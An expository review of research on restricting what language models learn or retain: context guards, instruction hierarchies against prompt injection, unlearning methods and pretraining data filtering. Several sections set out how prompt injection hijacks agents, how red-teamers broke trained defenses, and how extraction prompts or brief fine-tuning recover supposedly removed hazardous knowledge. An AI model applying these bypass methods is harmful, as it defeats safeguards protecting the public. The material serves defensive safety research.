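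Results varied between models. Accuracy on news topics fell by 48 points on OPT and 40 points on Cerebras, two other models with 13 billion weights. Si and colleagues call overall performance comparable to the original, which is hard to reconcile with losses of that size. In the LLaMA family, the version with 7 billion weights still scored 51% on the forbidden task, while the one with 30 billion fell to 31% and lost no more than four points on any other task. The method may therefore work better on larger models, though three sizes of one family are weak evidence, and each test set had only 100 examples.

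The block also weakened when prompts differed from those used in training, and accuracy on the forbidden task recovered to as much as 52%. In a separate test, the researchers blocked translation from English into German. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, the original model scored 7.2 without demonstrations and 18.2 with them. The guarded model scored 1.3 with demonstrations, so the guard took away more than the demonstrations had added. This makes sense because the disable loss trains the model to avoid right answers rather than preventing it from learning them. The ability is only suppressed, and anyone who can detach the module gets the original model back.

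### Falling back on the answer without context

ICLGuard requires the owner to name the forbidden data. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much any context can worsen a model's answers. For instance, a busy nurse might give the model an example that labels a non-urgent patient "urgent". The safe baseline is the model's performance with no context, which developers can test thoroughly before release, whereas they cannot test every context that users will supply.

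The method relies on an earlier finding that models given false demonstrations often do best at an intermediate layer and then get worse in later layers, which researchers call overthinking. A system can read a provisional answer from each layer, so it can stop before the later layers make the answer worse. For a question $x$ with context $c$, the system returns a layer's most probable answer at the first layer where that answer's probability reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If no layer reaches the threshold, it discards the context and gives the baseline answer. Wynn and colleagues allow exits only in the second half of the layers, because earlier layers often give high probability to wrong answers.

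The remaining problem is choosing $\lambda$. Let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, let $\bar{y}_\lambda(x,c)$ be the system's answer, and let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the baseline answer. The loss due to context is

$$\ell_c = \ell(\bar{y}_\lambda(x,c),\,y) - \ell(\hat{y}(x),\,y)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. This loss is 1 if the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The risk is its average over the kinds of question and context the system will meet, and the operator chooses the largest acceptable value, $\epsilon$:

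$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\ell_c] \le \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, using context may cost at most five points of accuracy on average. A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test tries different thresholds on a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers, and selects a threshold $\hat\lambda$ for which

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the calibration set was misleading. The guarantee holds only if later questions and contexts resemble those in the calibration set.

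Learn-then-Test needs losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work counted negative losses as zero, which ignores every case where context helped and makes the system too cautious. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss and the risk limit to $\ell' = (\ell_c+1)/2$ and $\epsilon' = (\epsilon+1)/2$. Keeping the average of $\ell'$ below $\epsilon'$ is the same as keeping the original risk below $\epsilon$, so the guarantee still holds and helpful context lowers the measured risk.

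They tested the method on eight classification tasks, covering sentiment, hate speech and topics, and on a reading test in which some passages contain the answer and others contain only a plausible wrong one. They used five models with up to 8 billion weights. They replaced the classification labels with unrelated words such as "river" and "stone", because the models had memorized the datasets, and shuffled the labels to make harmful contexts. The measured risk stayed within the chosen limit for every model and task. It also stayed within the limit when harmful contexts made up anywhere from 5% to 90% of the total, as long as the calibration set had the same mix. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the system computed 53% fewer layers on average in the classification tasks than when negative losses counted as zero.

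On the reading test, the system discarded the context for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, the baseline answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. The fallback was therefore fairly well targeted, but the system still used 97% of misleading passages and relied on early exit to limit their effect.

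The guarantee covers an average, which can hide a lot of harm. Suppose half the contexts are harmful and lower accuracy by 20 points, while the other half are helpful and raise it by 20. The average risk is zero, so the system passes any positive limit, although users with harmful contexts are much worse off than with no context. Counting negative losses as zero is stricter but has the same weakness. If 10% of contexts are harmful and spoil 40% of the answers given with them, the risk is 0.04, still within a limit of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that neither version guarantees anything for harmful contexts alone or for the worst individual prompts.

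A more basic limitation for safety is that the loss measures only whether answers are correct. If a document accurately teaches a model something dangerous, the model's answers improve and the method counts the context as helpful. A developer could instead use a loss that penalizes dangerous answers, but would need a reliable way to recognize them and a baseline that was itself safe.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

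The approach with the most evidence from a recent commercial model filters by source. Because the developer's rules and outside text share one context, a web page containing a hidden command can hijack an agent that reads it. This is called prompt injection. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which sets whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In the current version, the model provider's system message comes first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, then the results of tools such as web searches.

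Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule exactly. Start with the set $B_0$ of all possible responses and go through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that source $i$ would accept, then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a reply in French, the model should reply in French without revealing the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request.

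The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks of this kind that a short program could grade. During training, another model kept writing lower-ranked messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranked rule. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as failure. When trained without these tasks, the model followed the ranking slightly more often, but its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 61% instead of 77%.

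Average success at following the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, some of them unlike the training tasks. Success rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, but only from 88% to 91% on an outside one. When the system message contained safety rules, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores on hard science and mathematics questions hardly changed. The model did worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66% and a user-preference score fell from 46% to 40%.

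Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and still succeeded on 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second copy of the model to check its answers reduced their success rate to 7.1%. An attacking model also became steadily more successful when the researchers trained it against a fixed version of the defended model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, likewise reports that models can give a user's request too much weight internally despite such training.

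Other work changes the number of ranks or marks text by source inside the model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalizes violations of the highest ones most heavily. It reports that this resolves conflicts better than standard preference training and leads to far fewer needless refusals. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, tag every token with a learned marker of its source and have the model summarize each segment separately before combining them, so that text from a tool is harder to mistake for a user's request. They developed the method after finding that a new form of prompt injection worked on GPT-4o 91% of the time, and they report that it makes models more robust to this and older attacks while preserving general performance.

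All of these methods control which commands a model obeys, but they leave it free to learn from any source. If a manual gives the operating pressure of a pump, the model is supposed to use the figure, and these methods do nothing to stop it from using a false one. The model can also learn a dangerous skill from a document. A rule in the system message can forbid it to help with that skill, and training on priorities makes it more likely to obey, but this stops the model only from using the skill openly, not from learning it.

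### Testing what a model learns

None of these studies gave a model accurate material on a dangerous subject and similar material on a harmless one, then measured how much it learned from each. They therefore don't directly show that any method can block harmful lessons while keeping useful ones. ICLGuard comes closest, but its forbidden tasks were harmless substitutes that the model could largely recognize from pretraining.

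Most of the models that researchers restricted were also small or old by late-2026 standards. The largest in the ICLGuard tests had 30 billion weights, and the largest in the early-exit tests had 8 billion. The most capable was probably GPT-5-Mini, which the OpenAI researchers tested only for obedience, safety and general ability. Size matters because larger models learn more from their context, as the experiments with flipped and meaningless labels showed. Early exit is also harder to use on long answers, because a model may be confident about only one or two words of a harmful response. Wynn and colleagues suggest averaging confidence over the whole answer but leave this to future work.

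A suitable test could borrow the design of CL-bench, which uses contexts with material that a model should not already know. Researchers would score the model, with and without the restriction, on one set of contexts about a restricted subject and another about related but harmless subjects. The hardest cases would be documents that teach both. A chapter on growing bacteria, for example, is useful to a hospital laboratory and to someone planning an attack, so a filter that accepts or rejects the whole chapter will be wrong for one of them.

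## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Controls on the context don't remove what a model already knows. If it learned something dangerous in pretraining, a user can get that information by asking a question that gets past its refusals. A developer could retrain the model from scratch without the dangerous material, but a large training run costs too much to repeat whenever someone finds something else to remove. Unlearning costs less because it needs only a fairly short round of further training on the finished model.

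### Three ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text $y$ after a prompt $x$. Ordinary training raises this probability. Gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set by minimizing

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent tries to make a model forget a text by lowering the logarithm of the text's probability, which has no lower limit, so the process never finishes. Once the probability is one in a million, gradient ascent pushes just as hard to make it one in a billion, and the damage spreads to everything else the model does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this "catastrophic collapse", in which the model quickly becomes useless and writes gibberish. Stopping early helps, but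 the right time to stop varies unpredictably from case to case.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with its original version, $\pi_{ref}$:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Each text pushes on the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but with a strength of

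$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{ref}^\beta}$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains against each text with a strength that starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, the strength falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely, so texts the model has already forgotten have little further effect on it. In a simple mathematical model, gradient ascent provably moves away from the original weights in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves away only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

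The researchers tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark that first teaches a model the biographies of 200 invented authors and then asks it to forget some of them. When the model had to forget 20 authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set made it behave much like a model that had never read about those authors, while keeping most of its usefulness. Training on the retain set also improved the forgetting, up to a point. The researchers suspect that this training preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts.

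Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal calculations instead of its outputs. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the list of numbers that represents a text at one chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ the same list in the original model. RMU picks a random direction $u$ and minimizes

$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

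The first term pushes the representation of every text in the forget set towards the same meaningless point, whose distance from the origin is set by $c$. The second, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the representations of other texts where they were. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed that this lowers the model's confidence in each word, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works poorly when applied to later layers, where representations can be too large for a fixed $c$, and fixed this by adjusting $c$ to their size. The loss does not require the layers after the steered one to lose what they store, because it is enough that they receive useless input.

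### What a score at chance means

Researchers usually test the removal of dangerous knowledge on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The public release has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it, so that publishing them would not help an attacker. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

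Blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores 25%. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. A low score is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the usual scoring takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most likely. A model that always prefers B will score about 25% however much it knows. A score at chance shows only that the model did not pick out the right answers in this format, not that the knowledge is gone or that harmless knowledge survived.

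The first results already showed signs of the second problem. Li and colleagues applied an early version of RMU to Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But within MMLU, accuracy on virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li and colleagues had used encyclopedia articles as the retain set because texts closer to the subject being removed tended to restore the knowledge. The retain set therefore did little to protect ordinary virology.

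### Measuring the damage nearby

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, extended the benchmark to cover both problems. Their version, WMDP++, adds 100 boundary questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, written in the style of the dangerous ones. It also adds three ways of trying to extract the unlearned knowledge. One uses the model's weights to search for an effective prompt, and the other two use only conversation. The benchmark reports the result of the most successful of the three.

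The study tested five methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B: RMU; NPO; SimNPO, which drops NPO's comparison with the original model; ELM, which trains a model to write about the subject as a novice would; and OrthoGrad, which adjusts each forgetting step to avoid reducing performance on the retain set. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in biology.

| Method | Target questions | Target questions under strongest extraction | MMLU | School and college biology | Boundary questions |
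|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69% | – | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 38% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 54% | 66% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 54% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 42% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 54% | 62% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look equally good in the target column, which is the one earlier work usually reported. Under extraction, RMU's score rose by only three points, while SimNPO recovered about 80% of the original model's above-chance accuracy. But RMU's resistance came with damage to other knowledge, as the last column shows. The model went from answering every boundary question correctly to guessing, and it lost half its accuracy in school and college biology. ELM protected boundary knowledge best, but it still got more than half of the boundary questions wrong, and extraction brought its target score back to 49%.

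RMU may have resisted extraction partly because it left the model unable to answer questions about anything, including dangerous topics. In the cybersecurity test, it lowered the same model's MMLU score to 23%, below chance, and its scores on target and boundary questions were all between 25% and 27%. NPO had the best boundary score on Llama in cybersecurity, 77%, but it had barely made the model forget the target material, lowering the target score only from 44% to 36%.

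On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on boundary questions from 98% to 47%, so a biologist using the model would lose about half of its correct answers in the neighbouring field. The usual tests showed little of this damage, with MMLU falling by one point and school and college biology by three. Extraction raised the target score from 32% to 36%. The result was still better than on Llama.

Most of the recovered knowledge came from the extraction method that needs access to the model's weights. When OrthoGrad was used to remove knowledge from Llama, for instance, this method raised accuracy from 27% to 62%, while the two conversational methods left it at chance. A company that keeps its weights private therefore usually faces a smaller risk. But with ELM on Zephyr, one of the conversational methods worked best, raising accuracy from 27% to 54%.

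These figures come from small models and a small test. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. That matters little for a fall of 50 points but makes smaller differences between methods unreliable. GPT-5.2 wrote the boundary questions, and a human expert checked only the ones on cybersecurity. Llama-3-8B answered all 100 boundary questions on biology correctly but missed a quarter of the school and college biology questions, so the boundary questions are probably easier than intended, perhaps because their wording reveals the answer. Where the researchers tuned a method themselves, they chose settings that balanced target accuracy against MMLU. Settings chosen to protect boundary knowledge might do better.

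Papers on new methods still often omit such tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), for example, measures forgetting on WMDP and general ability on MMLU, using models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. It again uses encyclopedia text as the retain set.

### Hints in the context

Diamant and colleagues also tested whether related examples in the context would bring the knowledge back. Before each biology question, they placed other questions with answers from the target set, the boundary set, or school and college biology. In most cases accuracy did not recover, and it often fell. Models treated with several quite different methods all scored the same 24.67% on target questions and exactly 25% on boundary questions, which suggests that they had started giving the same letter every time. If so, the test provides little evidence about whether they still had the knowledge.

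ELM on Zephyr was the exception. Its target score rose from 27% to 40% after examples of other target questions, 47% after boundary questions, and 56% after ordinary biology questions. Its boundary score rose from 28% to 93% after examples of other boundary questions. A few examples can hardly have taught the model that much biology, so unlearning must have suppressed both safe and dangerous knowledge rather than removing it.

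An earlier study, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024), found context more effective. It reports that five examples in the prompt, or a simple rewording of the question, could raise accuracy on unlearned questions more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only from below 10%, and guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the models were probably failing to give a usable answer at first. Diamant and colleagues always count the most likely of the four answer letters as the model's answer, which rules out such low starting scores and may explain part of the difference. Neither study's examples supplied the missing facts, but a document in the context could supply them, however thoroughly a developer had removed them from the model.

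Prompts can recover much of the knowledge that unlearning seems to remove. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, compared six unlearning methods on three models with up to 14 billion weights. They found that unlearning often works by disrupting the model's focus on the important words in a question, and that prompts that restored this focus also restored much of the knowledge. More destructive methods ruined the model's general ability because they penalized every word in the text to be forgotten, including common words the model needs in all contexts.

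### Relearning

Fine-tuning a model is a more powerful way to recover knowledge it has lost. But the model could instead be learning the material anew, since any model will learn biology if taught it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that distinguishes recovered knowledge from new learning.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and the model learned that date instead. If unlearning really removed the date, nobody could tell from the weights which world the model came from. In symbols, if $Y$ is the right answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, then the two share no information:

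$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

To estimate how close unlearning methods come to removing knowledge, researchers collected facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 unlearn all of them, retrained it on 628, and tested it on the other 157. Retraining could not teach the model those 157, so any that returned must have survived in the weights. Among models that had kept at least 95% of their accuracy on the retain set (the knowledge meant to be kept), accuracy on the 157 facts recovered to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every method they tried, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent.

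Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looks more robust for facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning than for facts learned in pretraining. This casts doubt on TOFU, where NPO had its best results, because models learn about its invented authors through fine-tuning, while dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining.

Relearning can need far less data than Deeb and Roger's 628 facts. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities of a model treated with RMU. According to that study, unlearning was about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training.

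### Why form matters more than topic

Earlier work suggested that harmless data revives forgotten knowledge more when it covers the same topic, so passages about Harry Potter would revive forgotten facts about Harry Potter more than other text would. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this work had used more training steps for the related texts than for the unrelated ones. When they used the same number of steps for every dataset and recorded the best score during training, most of the difference disappeared. Meaningless filler text in mock Latin revived about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as text about Harry Potter did.

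They then compared relearning data that shared the test's topic with data that shared its form. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights unlearned ten of the TOFU authors and, after relearning, was tested on whether it would again give their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different people, in the same wording as the test. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the first set brought back none of the names, while training on the second soon brought them back. The results were similar for NPO and a third method.

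The researchers explain this by splitting each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name that follows it. Because the template recurs in every answer, unlearning suppresses it more strongly than it suppresses any single name. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restores the template, and the model can then produce the name again because it never fully lost it.

The proposed remedy is to rewrite the questions in the forget set in many forms, so that there is no common template to suppress. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten set, no names returned. The model also needed fewer steps to forget and kept more of its other knowledge. Its answers about the remaining authors scored 0.41 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 after unlearning on the original set. This is an easy improvement, although the main evidence comes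 from fictional authors and uniform questions. The finding also creates a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune a model. They can screen the data for forbidden topics, but rejecting harmless data because its sentences have a familiar structure would turn away many legitimate customers.

### Sturdier removal

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general explanation that fits this one. A model's internal representations of different texts vary mostly along a few shared directions, with many minor directions that carry details of particular texts. Ordinary unlearning moves the representations mainly along the shared directions, and relearning easily moves them back. If representations vary by $\sigma_k^2$ along direction $k$, the share of the change that $T$ steps of relearning undo is roughly

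$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If some number of steps undoes 90% of the change along one direction, the same number undoes only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The researchers therefore remove the shared directions from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that forgetting happens mostly in the minor ones.

Xiao and colleagues used a version of Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 64.0% on the WMDP biology questions. After plain RMU it scored 26.7%, and retraining brought it back to 49.8%. Their best combination of techniques lowered the score to 22.8%, and retraining raised it only to 26.4%. The model's MMLU score stayed at 64.5%, compared with 65.1% originally. Most of this gain came from an earlier technique in the combination, which removes shared directions from each training update.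 Without the new method, the score after retraining was 29.7%. The new method helped more in cybersecurity, where it lowered the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%. The study did not test boundary questions or prompt-based extraction, so a model that passed its test might still have lost related knowledge that was not meant to be removed.

Another approach is to discard the old weights and train a new model by distillation. The new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Companies already do this to make smaller, cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model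 learned it much faster than the English-only model, so training the old model to imitate was not enough. But a student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did.

The same held when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model. It had only suppressed Korean, but a fresh student copied its behaviour without inheriting the hidden ability. Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

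$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Erasing more made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computing. This saving is modest, but the method saves more work in sorting data, because the developer has to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining text as wanted or unwanted.

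Those results come from models with about 100 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, a real model with 2 billion weights, the method slowed the return of WMDP knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88% and did not clearly outperform competing methods. Lee and colleagues attribute these shortcomings to limited computing power, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training used.

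Distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes. If unlearning has suppressed safe boundary knowledge along with its target, as ELM did on Zephyr, that knowledge is still in the teacher and a developer might restore it, but a fresh student would probably never acquire it. Distillation is therefore worthwhile only when the unlearning before it was precise, and the results on WMDP++ suggest that unlearning seldom is.

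Developers can avoid some of this by preparing for removal before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models with separate components, called sinks, that a developer can switch off to remove what the model learned from a particular source. With the Harry Potter sink off, a model fine-tuned on part of the books relearned them no faster than one that had never seen them, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning reversed NPO, an unlearning method applied after training. But sinks work only for material that the developer identifies before training, which the developer could instead leave out of the training data.

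## Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also remove unwanted material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker who gets the finished model should then be able to recover much less from its weights. However, the developer has to decide what to remove before there is a model to test, and correcting a mistake may take another training run.

### Why ignorance should outlast forgetting

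After unlearning, fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that is still in the weights, but a model that was never trained on a fact has to learn it from new material.

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, under which the weights share no information with a fact $Y$, makes this difference exact. Pretraining calculates the weights $\theta$ from a body of text $D$, starting from random numbers that have nothing to do with $Y$. A calculation cannot add information about $Y$ that its inputs lack, so

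$$I(\theta;\,Y) \le I(D;\,Y)$$

If no trace of the fact remains in the text, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. Unlearning has no such guarantee because it starts from weights that already contain the fact.

The guarantee depends on a perfect filter. Traces of $Y$ can survive in pages the filter missed, or in harmless pages from which a reader could infer $Y$. The guarantee also covers only what the model learns in training, not what a user later puts in the context.

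### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an imperfect filter works. Casper had argued for scoped models two years earlier. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the data. They wanted the models to lack knowledge of the biology covered by WMDP.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for key terms, which a language model drew from 24,453 documents on the target subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, go straight into the training data. This search takes little computing, but it also flags harmless text, such as a hospital leaflet that names two germs. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents determines which flagged documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed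 to train the language model.

Training also had two phases, with 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens richer in scientific and instructional material. In the first phase, every filtered model was trained without the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the total. In the second phase, the strong filter again removed all flagged documents, or 9.36% of the total. The weak filter, which added the classifier, removed 4.96%, so it kept almost half of the documents that the word search alone would have removed.

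The researchers also made the WMDP test harder to pass by guessing, after finding that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, they didn't show the model the options together, but compared the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

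On the second version, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful text. So on ordinary questions, filtering was no more thorough than the best later treatment.

O'Brien and colleagues found that removing the text caused no apparent overall loss on 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects or on tests of common sense and reading. The other four subjects are the closest to the knowledge being removed. They scored school and college biology separately, but did not score virology and medical genetics as knowledge worth keeping, because these overlap too much with WMDP. The word search probably did the most damage to knowledge of those subjects. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much text may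 also affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

Filtering's main advantage appeared under fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models on 305 million tokens about the target subject for 10,000 steps, each adjusting the weights to a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted this training substantially better than the others, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it soon undid circuit breaking. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model for a harmless purpose is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge.

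Ten thousand steps is limited protection, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers point out that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, because creating the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would need rarer expertise. A government could afford to produce it, though the expense might stop an amateur.

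The team also tried adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the target documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the second phase of training. The filtered models often scored higher on WMDP afterwards. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology writing helped the models guess, and that scattered errors did not teach them a coherent false belief.

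All these models were weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the WMDP questions, and they did not turn any of the models into chatbots. Stronger models might make better use of whatever a filter misses.

### Putting the missing text in the context

O'Brien and colleagues built another test from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers to find out whether a filtered model can use knowledge it never learned. For each abstract, a language model wrote a multiple-choice question that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models being tested answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

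Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the abstract was in the context, so filtering had left the ability to read biology intact. Models that had also been through circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. The combination also resisted prompts containing solved examples, which filtering alone resisted less well than circuit breaking did. But no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

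In the test, the models only had to find an answer in a short text. Learning a laboratory technique from many papers is much harder, as the low scores on CL-bench suggest. The researchers add that someone who can search for a dangerous document could simply read it, so a model that repeats its contents gives limited help. A company that keeps its weights private may even benefit from this weakness, because it could give trusted users a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else.

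### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents discards useful text when only a few sentences are unwanted, and it can also miss unwanted text in the documents that remain. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to keep medicine, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, out of models while preserving biology, the most closely related field.

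Because billions of tokens are too many to label by hand, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can describe in words, and found 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count. They then trained a much smaller classifier, with 224 million weights, on these labels and used it to label the rest of the data. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because a word such as "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program.

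There are two ways to use the labels. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each of these tokens with a blank marker. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, the researchers trained models with 521 million weights on data after filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then measured how well each model predicted medical and biology papers. When both methods made predictions of medical papers equally worse, token filtering did less harm to predictions of biology papers.

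They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights to see how the effect changed with size. If $C$ is the computing used to train a filtered model and $C_0(L)$ is what an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error $L$ on medical text, the slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

At the largest model size, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

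The slowdown grows with scale because a filtered model's error on medical text falls more slowly as training expands. Suppose the error is $aC^{-b}$ without filtering and $a'C^{-b'}$ with it, where $b'$ is smaller than $b$. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$S = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-b'/b}$$

If $b'$ were half of $b$, a hundredfold increase in computing would multiply the slowdown by ten. No one knows whether this continues in commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger.

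The 1.8-billion-parameter models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects. The models' answers to common health questions were often confused or plainly false. One included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

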